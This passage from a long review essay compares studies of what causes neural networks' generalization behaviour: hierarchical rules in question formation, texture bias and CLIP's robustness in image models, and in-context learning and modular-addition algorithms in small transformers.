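The test comes from an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. He claimed that children rarely hear questions like the second one, yet all learn the hierarchical rule, so humans must have an innate bias towards it. Other linguists dispute that such questions are rare.

### Networks built like trees

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, kept the data and the objective fixed and varied the architecture. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state. They combined three kinds of recurrent unit (SRN, GRU and LSTM) with three kinds of attention, the mechanism for looking back at earlier words. These are the median scores over 100 seeds:

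| | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed to learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Switching from attention by position to attention by content raises the SRN's score by 21 points and lowers the GRU's by 61. The average effect on these two units is a drop of 20 points, which is far from the actual effect on either one.

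McCoy and colleagues also built networks whose connections follow each sentence's parse tree, the diagram that shows which words group together. These networks scored 99%, while the comparable sequential network scored 3%. On a second task, making a verb agree with its subject rather than with the nearest noun, the tree networks scored 94% and no sequential network scored above 5%. They therefore credited the tree-structured architecture.

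But the tree networks also received the correct parse of every sentence, so McCoy and colleagues ran two controls. They gave a sequential network the parse as brackets in the text and gave a tree network incorrect parse trees.

| | Question task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, no parse | 1% | 4% |
| Sequential, correct parse in brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree, wrong parse | 5% | 7% |
| Tree, correct parse | 99% | 94% |

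The agreement results almost exactly match the table in which both factors are needed. A correct parse is information about the sentences, so counting it as data is as reasonable as counting it as architecture.

In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues changed only the data. When they also trained a sequential GRU on unambiguous questions and added auxiliaries to the agreement sentences, its score on the agreement task rose from 4% to 99%. They discounted this result because the added questions happened to contain examples of the agreement pattern being tested. That is a good reason to deny that the network had a general hierarchical bias, but changing the data still had the same effect on this task as the tree architecture.

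### Child-directed speech and depth

Mueller and Linzen (2023) varied both data and architecture in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*. They first trained transformers to fill in missing stretches of ordinary English, then trained them briefly on the question task. The English was either 5 million words of speech to children or about 10 million words of Wikipedia.

| Layers in each half of the network | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
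|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Mueller and Linzen attributed the hierarchical rule to both simpler training language and deeper networks, and found that depth mattered more than width. The advantage of child-directed speech is 41 points with two layers and 22 with sixteen, so the effect of the data depends on the architecture.

The comparison slightly favours child-directed speech, because the researchers chose the length of the first training stage that worked best for that corpus and used it for Wikipedia too. They also ran the first stage only once per configuration, so the variation they report comes only from the second stage. Adding child-directed speech did not always help. When they added it to 100 million words of Wikipedia, the score fell from 27% to 20%, a difference they didn't consider significant.

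### Longer training or a different objective?

Earlier studies had found that transformers without this first stage follow word order. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attributed this to the length of training, which counts as an optimizer setting. The earlier researchers had stopped training once the score on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off. Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps with ten seeds, and the average score on the new questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to between 80% and 90%.

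With longer training, most seeds learned the hierarchical rule at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallow and deep ends of the two-to-ten-layer range.

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the training objectives also differed. The earlier studies had trained networks to predict only the output, whereas Murty and colleagues had trained theirs to predict every token, including those of the original statement. In the first example in the table, the statement, full stop and question marker take up 11 tokens and the question takes up 10. Language modelling sums the cross-entropy over all 21 tokens, while the output-only objective sums it over only the last 10.

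Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each and long training throughout. Only language modelling did well on every task, a difference they attributed to the objective. On English questions it averaged about 75%, and no other objective averaged more than 60%, even after they tried other depths, widths and numbers of attention heads.

The standard output-only setup uses a separate network to read the statement, so comparing it with language modelling changes the architecture as well as the objective. Ahuja and colleagues' cleanest comparison trains the same kind of network under both objectives, and it gives the weakest support for an effect of the objective. With twelve layers and the output-only objective, the network learned the hierarchical rule perfectly from three of five random seeds. On two other tasks, the output-only version matched language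 modelling at some settings.

Also, not every architecture needs language modelling to learn the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues' GRU learned the rule with language modelling but not with the output-only objective. But McCoy and colleagues' GRU with attention by position had reached 78% with the output-only objective.

Murty and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues each gave an incomplete explanation of the same earlier failures. The earlier transformers had lacked both long training and a language-modelling objective. Transformers trained on language modelling but stopped early scored below 40%, and those trained for a long time with the output-only objective usually scored well below those trained on language modelling.

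### Which sentences the network copies

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used the same six-layer transformer, language-modelling objective, optimizer and 300,000 training steps throughout. It kept the questions in the training data the same and varied only the statements to be copied, with 50 seeds for each dataset. Whether the networks learned the hierarchical rule depended on centre embedding, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as "that doesn't bark" does in "The dog that doesn't bark does bite".

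When the training data had no centre-embedded statements, none of the networks trained from 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. Qin and colleagues attributed hierarchical learning to the data, and noted that earlier work had attributed it to the architecture or objective.

The centre-embedded statements also had to vary in structure. Networks trained on 50,000 of them with fewer than five sentence structures memorized the structures and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, the networks' scores swung up and down during training, and with at least 50, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

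When a dataset mixed the two kinds of statement, runs that stabilized ended near either 0% or 100%, depending on the seed. An average of 75% may therefore mean that most networks learned the rule and a few did not. For this reason, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which varies both depth and the mix of sentences, trains 80 networks per configuration. It also doubles training to 600,000 steps.

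### Varying several factors together

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) tested the effect of architecture by adding a stack to three kinds of network. A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out, which suits nested clauses because the most recently opened clause has to close first. They trained every network on language modelling, and each had about 200,000 weights.

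The recurrent networks failed to learn even the training task. The best transformer used a stack that tracks many possible parses at once, and it produced the entire question correctly 32% of the time on average. Earlier studies had typically reported 0% on this stricter measure, although McCoy and colleagues' tree networks had reached 69%. DuSell and Cotterell attributed this result to the architecture, but on the agreement task their best network still tended to follow the word-order rule.

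Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a similar problem with brackets. A network has to accept or reject strings of brackets, and the training data fit two rules: a string is accepted if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only if its brackets are properly nested. The rules give different answers for "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations of three depths, two numbers of attention heads and three strengths of weight decay.

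One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay made nesting more common in two-layer networks and counting more common in one-layer and three-layer networks. Someone who studied only one depth could have credited weight decay with either rule, depending on the depth.

### The configurations side by side

The next table lists the main results for English questions. "Early" means training stopped when performance on familiar sentences levelled off, and "long" means it ran for about 300,000 steps. Scores are for the first word unless the table gives another measure.

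| Architecture | Loss covers | Centre-embedded statements to copy | Training | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | output | yes | early | 1% | McCoy and colleagues |
| GRU, attention by position | output | yes | early | 78% | McCoy and colleagues |
| Tree GRU, correct parses | output | yes | early | 99% | McCoy and colleagues |
| Transformer, first trained on speech to children | output | yes | brief second stage | 73% | Mueller and Linzen |
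| Transformer | all tokens | yes | early | below 40% | Murty and colleagues |
| Transformer | all tokens | yes | long | 75% to 90% | Murty and colleagues; Ahuja and colleagues |
| Transformer | output | yes | long | 60% at best | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Transformer | all tokens | no | long | no seed learned the rule | Qin and colleagues |
| Transformer with stack | all tokens | yes | until convergence | 32% of whole questions | DuSell and Cotterell |
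| Transformer | output | no | long | **not tried** | |
| Tree GRU, correct parses | output | no | early | **not tried** | |
| GRU, attention by position | all tokens | yes | long | **not tried** | |
| Transformer with stack | all tokens | no | until convergence | **not tried** | |

Most of the verdicts are compatible because they come from comparing different rows of what could be one norm of reaction. Qin and colleagues started from a transformer with a favourable objective and long training, and removed the centre-embedded statements. McCoy and colleagues included such statements, but most of their sequential networks still followed word order. The statements were therefore crucial for the transformer but insufficient for most of the sequential networks.

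The conclusions conflict only when researchers generalize beyond the setups they tested. McCoy and colleagues suggested that human-like generalization may require syntactic structure in the architecture, but ordinary transformers later passed the same first-word test. Qin and colleagues call centre-embedded sentences essential for learning the hierarchical rule, but they showed this for only one architecture and one objective. A tree network might learn the rule without them.

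The effects of the data and the objective may well depend on each other. A network can copy "The dog that doesn't bark does bite" word by word without using any grammar. Under language modelling, it must also predict the statement when it first appears, and to choose between *does* and *do* after "bark" it has to keep track of the subject, "dog". Centre-embedded statements would then teach hierarchy mainly when the loss covers their first appearance. Training transformers to predict only the output, with and without these statements in the data, would help to test this.

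Each study credited a factor it varied. This is partly unavoidable, since a factor that stays fixed can't show an effect. But the studies didn't credit every factor they varied. Mueller and Linzen varied width and concluded that it played a minor role. McCoy and colleagues changed the data and saw a 95-point jump, but still credited the architecture.

DuSell and Cotterell argue that, in a sense, a bias always belongs to the learner, because for any training set someone could construct a learner unaffected by the hints in the data. But the data could also determine which rule was learned in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, where both tree and sequential networks perfectly learned whichever rule the training questions clearly supported.

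### The same answer from different mechanisms

Whether a network gets the first word of a question right is weak evidence about how it works. DuSell and Cotterell's ordinary transformer usually put the main clause's auxiliary first, as the hierarchical rule requires, but when its whole question matched one of the two rules, it was more often the word-order rule. Murty and colleagues found that even networks that failed the test had internal computations resembling roughly correct parse trees.

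Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. Li and colleagues found two kinds of head that tracked nesting, and both were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. They then forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks with the first kind became worse at applying the rule, but networks with the second kind became better, so the second kind had been interfering with the rule even though it was more common in networks that followed it.

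A single network can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30% on the new questions, and switched off selected heads without changing any weights. With one selection the remaining network scored 100%, and with another it scored 0%. The same search found neither rule in untrained networks. They could still find both rules for most of the rest of training, even as the full network came closer to the hierarchical rule. Adding 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule changed the network's score, and they could no longer find a part that followed word order.

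## Why do image models rely on texture, and what made CLIP robust?

Researchers who studied grammar used much the same test but disagreed about what caused the results. Researchers who study image models have also disagreed about whether the models have the property they are trying to explain. One question is why convolutional networks seem to recognize objects by surface texture rather than shape. Another is why CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images, loses less accuracy than earlier models when the pictures change in style or source. Leading papers on both questions attributed the results mainly to the data.

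### The cue-conflict test

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both suggest the same answer, so a correct label doesn't show which of them a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with images in which one object has another's surface, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The result is a single number:

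shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For an image of a cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among answers of these two kinds. It was 95.9% for people and between 17% and 43% for four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including 22% for ResNet-50.

To test whether the training images caused the reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. Training a ResNet-50 on this Stylized-ImageNet instead of the original images raised its shape bias by 59 points to 81%, with no change to the architecture.

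They also trained BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of the image, not how the patches are arranged. The next table gives the percentage of test images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of images.

| Architecture | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
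| BagNet, patches 33 pixels wide | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, patches 9 pixels wide | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Restricting the network to the smallest patches lowers accuracy by 23 points on ImageNet and 69 on Stylized-ImageNet. These results don't measure shape bias, but they suggest that a network can learn to use shape from stylized images only if its architecture can combine distant parts of a picture. This case therefore resembles the both-needed table.

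### Augmentation, objective and architecture compared

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first checked whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as networks trained to name the small one. The researchers concluded that the bias comes from training on ImageNet, and then tried to find which aspect of that training was responsible.

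These are some of the effects they measured, all for ResNet-50 except where the table names another architecture:

| Change | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Crop photographs at the centre instead of at random | 19.5% → 28.4% |
| Distort colours | 19.5% → 25.8% |
| Blur | 19.5% → 25.2% |
| Add noise | 19.5% → 30.7% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise together | 19.5% → 36.1% |
| The same, with larger random crops, more frequent augmentation and three times as much training | 19.5% → 62.2% |
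| Learn to detect how far an image has been rotated, instead of its label | 21.9% → 32.3% |
| Use AlexNet instead of ResNet-50 | 21.9% → 29.8% |
| Replace convolution with attention | 23.2% → 20.2% |

(The starting points differ because the experiments used slightly different versions of ResNet-50 and different training procedures.)

Hermann and colleagues found that architecture and objective both matter, but that the statistics of the training data matter most. Their comparison favoured augmentation, however, because augmentations can be combined in a way that architectures can't. The 43-point rise from augmentation is larger than the other effects, but it combines six changes. The last of these, longer training, is an optimizer setting that added 7 points. With random crops, the largest effect of a single augmentation on ResNet-50 was 11 points, about the same as the effect of the rotation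 objective. AlexNet and VGG-16, which the researchers trained with the same optimizer settings, differed by 17 points. With centre crops, adding noise raised the shape bias by 17 points, while AlexNet and VGG-16 differed by 22.

The augmentations' effects also overlap. Colour distortion, blur and noise raise the shape bias by 17 points when used together, less than the 23-point sum of their separate effects.

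One apparent effect of the objective turned out to come from augmentation. SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one photograph, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for the network trained on labels. But SimCLR uses colour distortion and blur, and a network trained on labels with the same augmentation reached 40.4%.

The effects of objective and architecture were only roughly independent, though Hermann and colleagues describe them as largely independent. The rotation objective raised the shape bias by 17 points with AlexNet and by 10 with ResNet-50. The Exemplar objective made almost no difference with AlexNet and lowered the shape bias by 7.5 points with ResNet-50. They also found that higher learning rates produced more shape bias, so all four factors had some effect.

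The augmentation experiments used the same underlying photographs throughout. Data augmentation can count as part of the objective just as well as part of the data, so someone could accept every number in the table and conclude that the objective mattered most.

### When the measure changes the ranking

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a network uses shape more or because it uses texture less. Hermann and colleagues published both parts of the ratio, and these give a different picture of two of the changes:

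| Network | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| AlexNet, trained on labels | 29.8% | 17.5% | 41.2% |

Changing the objective had a larger effect on shape bias than changing the architecture did (10.4 points against 7.9), but a smaller effect on how often the network named the shape (0.7 points against 4.0). The network trained on rotation became worse at recognizing textures and hardly any better at recognizing shapes. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was also much lower (44% against 76%).

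A network's outputs are also a poor guide to the information it contains. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%, although AlexNet itself usually classified the images by texture. Measuring the bias at that layer might have shown no texture bias to explain.

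Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the cue-conflict test. They point out that style transfer carries over colours and bits of outline along with the texture, and spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More generally, a network might prefer texture when it conflicts with shape but not need it in ordinary pictures.

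They instead weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as parts of an object. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

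| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. The two ResNet-50 rows support the second point, since the modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the 6 × 6 shuffle without changing the architecture. EfficientNet's low score suggests that architecture may matter too.

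The first point is less secure, because the cues were not weakened equally. In a nearly identical setting, the smoothing left 52% of the texture, by the researchers' own measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling therefore doesn't show that the network depends more on shape than on texture. Comparing people and networks on the same test is safer. When the texture was smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so even on this test the network depended on texture much more than people did.

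Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small shapes, so they counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would be texture under that definition.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on satellite and medical images. The networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. This is further evidence, independent of the cue-conflict test, that the data matter.

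### What was different about CLIP

Of the models in Burgert and colleagues' table, CLIP matched people most closely, and they suggest that learning from language may explain this. But CLIP also learned from different images than the other models, which could explain the match instead. Researchers had already faced the same difficulty in explaining CLIP's robustness.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network that each turn their input into a vector. It is trained with a contrastive loss, which is low when each image's vector is closer to the vector for its own caption than to those for the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each label, and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the photograph's. CLIP can therefore be tested on ImageNet's categories without being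 trained on ImageNet.

ImageNet models typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later set of test photographs collected in nearly the same way as the original. OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6. They also did unusually well on sketches, artistic renditions of objects, and objects photographed from odd angles.

A model that is better on ImageNet is usually better on the other tests too, so researchers compare models by effective robustness:

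ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet and acc₂ is its accuracy on the other test. The curve β, fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, predicts acc₂ from acc₁. If ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy scores 69%, the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

### How the candidate causes were separated

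Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations for this advantage.

- Training set size. CLIP learned from 400 million images. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness, so Fang and colleagues ruled size out.
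- Language during training. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one ResNet-50 on these captions and another on the usual labels. Neither was more robust than ordinary ImageNet models.
- Prompts. They tried over a hundred combinations of templates and category names with a trained CLIP model. Some raised its effective robustness, but only by making it less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.
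- The contrastive loss. Several contrastive methods that use images alone produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.
- The distribution of the training images. This was the explanation they accepted, mainly because of experiments with YFCC, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs.

A CLIP model trained on YFCC scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. Fang and colleagues then trained a network on the same photographs with SimCLR, which uses no text, and fine-tuned it on labels that they obtained by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. Combining these results with the ImageNet captions experiment fills a complete two-by-two table:

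| Training images | Labels | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | not robust | not robust |
| YFCC | robust | robust |

The experiments would have shown any interaction between captions and data, so they are stronger evidence than most of the grammar studies offer. However, the comparisons within each row are not perfectly controlled. On the ImageNet photographs, the caption network was trained with AdamW for 32 passes through the data, and the label network with SGD for 90. The two can be compared at equal accuracy by interpolating between the published figures for label networks trained on 30% and 40% of the photographs. The caption network then scores 1.0 to 1.4 points lower on three of the shifted tests and 2.2 points higher on the one with odd angles, which gives little sign that the difference in optimizer hid a large benefit from captions.

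The design could have missed an interaction between the data and the contrastive loss. Contrastive training didn't help on ImageNet, but both robust networks trained on YFCC had used it, since SimCLR is contrastive too. Testing whether varied data are enough without a contrastive loss would require a YFCC network trained only on labels. Fang and colleagues trained one, but its ImageNet accuracy was under 6%, too low for a useful comparison. Their results therefore fit a both-needed table, with varied data as D1 and a contrastive loss in place of A1, as well as they fit the conclusion that only the data matter.

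The prompt experiments have a similar gap, because they used a model that had already learned from varied data. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

Later comparisons support the broad pattern. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on any of six large image-text collections were robust, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs were not.

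### Robust compared with what?

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, questioned the use of ImageNet accuracy as the baseline for comparing robustness, because ImageNet test images resemble the training data of ImageNet models but not that of YFCC models. They made a second test set from YFCC photographs and compared the same models on ImageNetV2 again. The YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was YFCC accuracy.

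They proposed predicting the shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies, x and y, at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), expit reverses that transformation, and w₁, w₂ and b are fitted to the models. Under this measure, the advantage of CLIP models shrank. Shi and colleagues give exact figures for a similar comparison involving CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. Models trained on ImageNet had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on one shifted test when CIFAR-10 accuracy was the only reference, and 0.6 when ImageNet accuracy was included.

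If little effective robustness remains, there is little to divide among the factors. But the new baseline may remove part of the effect of the data, because it holds accuracy on YFCC test photographs fixed, and training on YFCC photographs helps raise that accuracy. The measure is therefore more useful for checking whether a model does better than its other scores suggest than for estimating the effect of changing the dataset.

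### Were the test images really new?

CLIP might also have seen pictures very similar to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had near duplicates in ImageNet's training set.

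They started from 201 million images, removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was, and trained CLIP again on the rest. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Close matches therefore explained roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

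This left many other drawings in the training set. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed close matches but could leave sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4% of a similarly reduced training set, or 12 million images, were still sketches, paintings or other renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as natural photographs. This model did much worse on renditions, so they concluded that training on renditions accounted for a significant part of CLIP's earlier success.

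Both results suggest that CLIP's robustness came from its data, but they support different explanations. Fang and colleagues credited the diversity of the training images, which suggests that varied photographs help a network cope with kinds of picture it has never seen. The 2024 experiment suggests that, for sketches at least, much of the benefit came from sketches in the training data.

### How far "the data did it" is supported

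The texture experiments give the clearer causal result because Geirhos and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the images. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet is enough to switch its preference from texture to shape on the cue-conflict test. But Stylized-ImageNet was designed to make texture useless, so the 59-point shift measures the effect of an extreme change in the data.

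Hermann and colleagues go further and suggest that people and networks may differ mainly because of the data they see, but none of the experiments tests this directly. People also differ from ResNet-50 in architecture, objective and learning procedure, and the most shape-biased network in that study had a shape bias of 62%, far below the human 96%.

Fang and colleagues had a harder task, because CLIP's training images, loss and use of language had all changed together. They tested the effect of captions by holding the images fixed, which gives good evidence that captions aren't necessary for robustness. Their evidence about the images is less specific, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in size, subject matter, style and how people selected the photographs, and the experiments don't separate the effect of diversity from these other differences.

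The two properties may also be partly the same. The classifier that separated photographs from renditions relied largely on texture, labelling pictures with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. A network that relies on texture should do badly on such pictures. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, colour distortion, blur, noise and larger crops together raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 22.4% to 30.9%, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 73.5%. By the usual measure, this is a gain in effective robustness, and it required no new photographs, captions or contrastive loss.

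## Which factors decide the algorithm that a small transformer learns?

Researchers who studied grammar and image models mostly inferred how a network works from its answers. Small transformers trained on simpler tasks are easier to inspect closely. For one task, researchers can write test questions that two strategies would answer differently. For another, they have worked out the calculation from the trained weights.

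### Learning from the prompt

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The alternative, in-weights learning, is to recall an answer that training stored in the weights.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked whether in-context learning comes from the architecture or the data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight labelled pictures and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorizing labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth picture's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so a network could instead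 copy the label from one of those pictures.

To see which strategy a network used, researchers tested it on sequences of two unfamiliar characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random. Memorized labels don't help on this test, and guessing is right half the time. A separate test measured recall, using familiar characters that didn't appear earlier in the sequence.

Transformers learned from the context only when the data had enough bursty sequences and enough different characters. A higher proportion of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened recall. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of the sequences bursty, had the same effects.

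Chan and colleagues also varied how skewed the character frequencies were, making the frequency of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all characters were equally common, and the transformer learned from the context but didn't recall labels. With strong skew, it recalled labels, at least for the most common characters, but didn't learn from the context. At α = 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, the same network could do both.

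One test of the architecture kept the data that favoured in-context learning but replaced the transformer with a plain recurrent network or an LSTM. It covered two depths of each kind, with 15 combinations of learning-rate settings at each depth. None of the 60 networks did better than guessing on the unfamiliar characters.

| In-context learning | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few bursts or characters | not tried | weak or absent |
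| Many bursts and 1,600 characters | absent | present |

This nearly matches the both-needed table. The missing cell, a recurrent network trained on less favourable data, would probably match too, since the network fails even on favourable data. But other datasets might give a different result. Earlier researchers had trained networks for in-context learning directly, by changing the labels in every sequence, and a recurrent network might learn it from such data. The title of Chan and colleagues' paper credits the data, but they conclude that architecture and data are both key.

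### Why the ability can fade

The result also depends on when training stops. Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers for up to 50 million steps, with bursts in every sequence. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while recall slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. A comparison with recurrent networks after in-context learning had disappeared might have shown no effect of architecture. Longer training removed the more general strategy here, unlike in the grammar experiments, where it produced the more general rule.

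Making the transformer deeper had no consistent effect on the fading. Using more characters slowed it, and moderate skew delayed it. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it, though Singh and colleagues used only two seeds per setting.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the fading to two strategies, in-context learning and a hybrid, that compete but also support each other during training. In the hybrid, which eventually takes over, the network recalls a label from its weights but chooses only among the labels in the context. The two strategies share parts of the network, and in-context learning emerges quickly only because the hybrid is developing at the same time. In-context learning persisted when the ninth picture exactly matched one of the labelled pictures, so the effect of longer training depends on the data.

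### Two ways to add on a circle

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, so 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do this. Later researchers named the method the clock because the network represents each number as a point on a circle. Modulo 5, neighbouring numbers can be 72° apart, which puts 2 at 144° and 4 at 288°. The angles add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 1.

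The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself. To add angles in this form, it has to multiply:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Attention makes this possible, because it multiplies information from each token by a weight that itself depends on the input.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks use another method, which they called the pizza. The network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 2 and 4, the midpoint is at 216°, about 0.31 of the way from the centre to the circle. The other pairs that sum to 1 are 0 and 1, whose midpoint is at 36°, and 3 and 3, whose midpoint is at 216°. All three midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, using additions and absolute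 values, which ordinary layers calculate easily.

For a candidate answer c to the sum a + b, the two methods give these scores, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm gives every correct answer a score of 1. The pizza algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 for 3 + 3 but only 0.31 for 2 + 4, because 2 and 4 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is near the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. On a circle where that angle is 144°, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge.

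### Changing the attention and the width

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied how much of the normal attention mechanism they kept:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the usual matrix of attention weights, J is a matrix of ones, and α is the attention rate. At α = 0, every token gets equal weight regardless of the input. The experiments also varied the network's width.

All the networks in the comparison added perfectly, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the methods. They used two other measures:

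- Distance irrelevance is low when the score for the correct answer depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the pizza. It was 0.17 in an example with constant attention and 0.85 in one with normal attention.
- Gradient symmetricity is near 1 when small changes to the representations of the two numbers affect the output in the same way. The clock lacks this symmetry. The same two networks scored 0.99 and 0.33.

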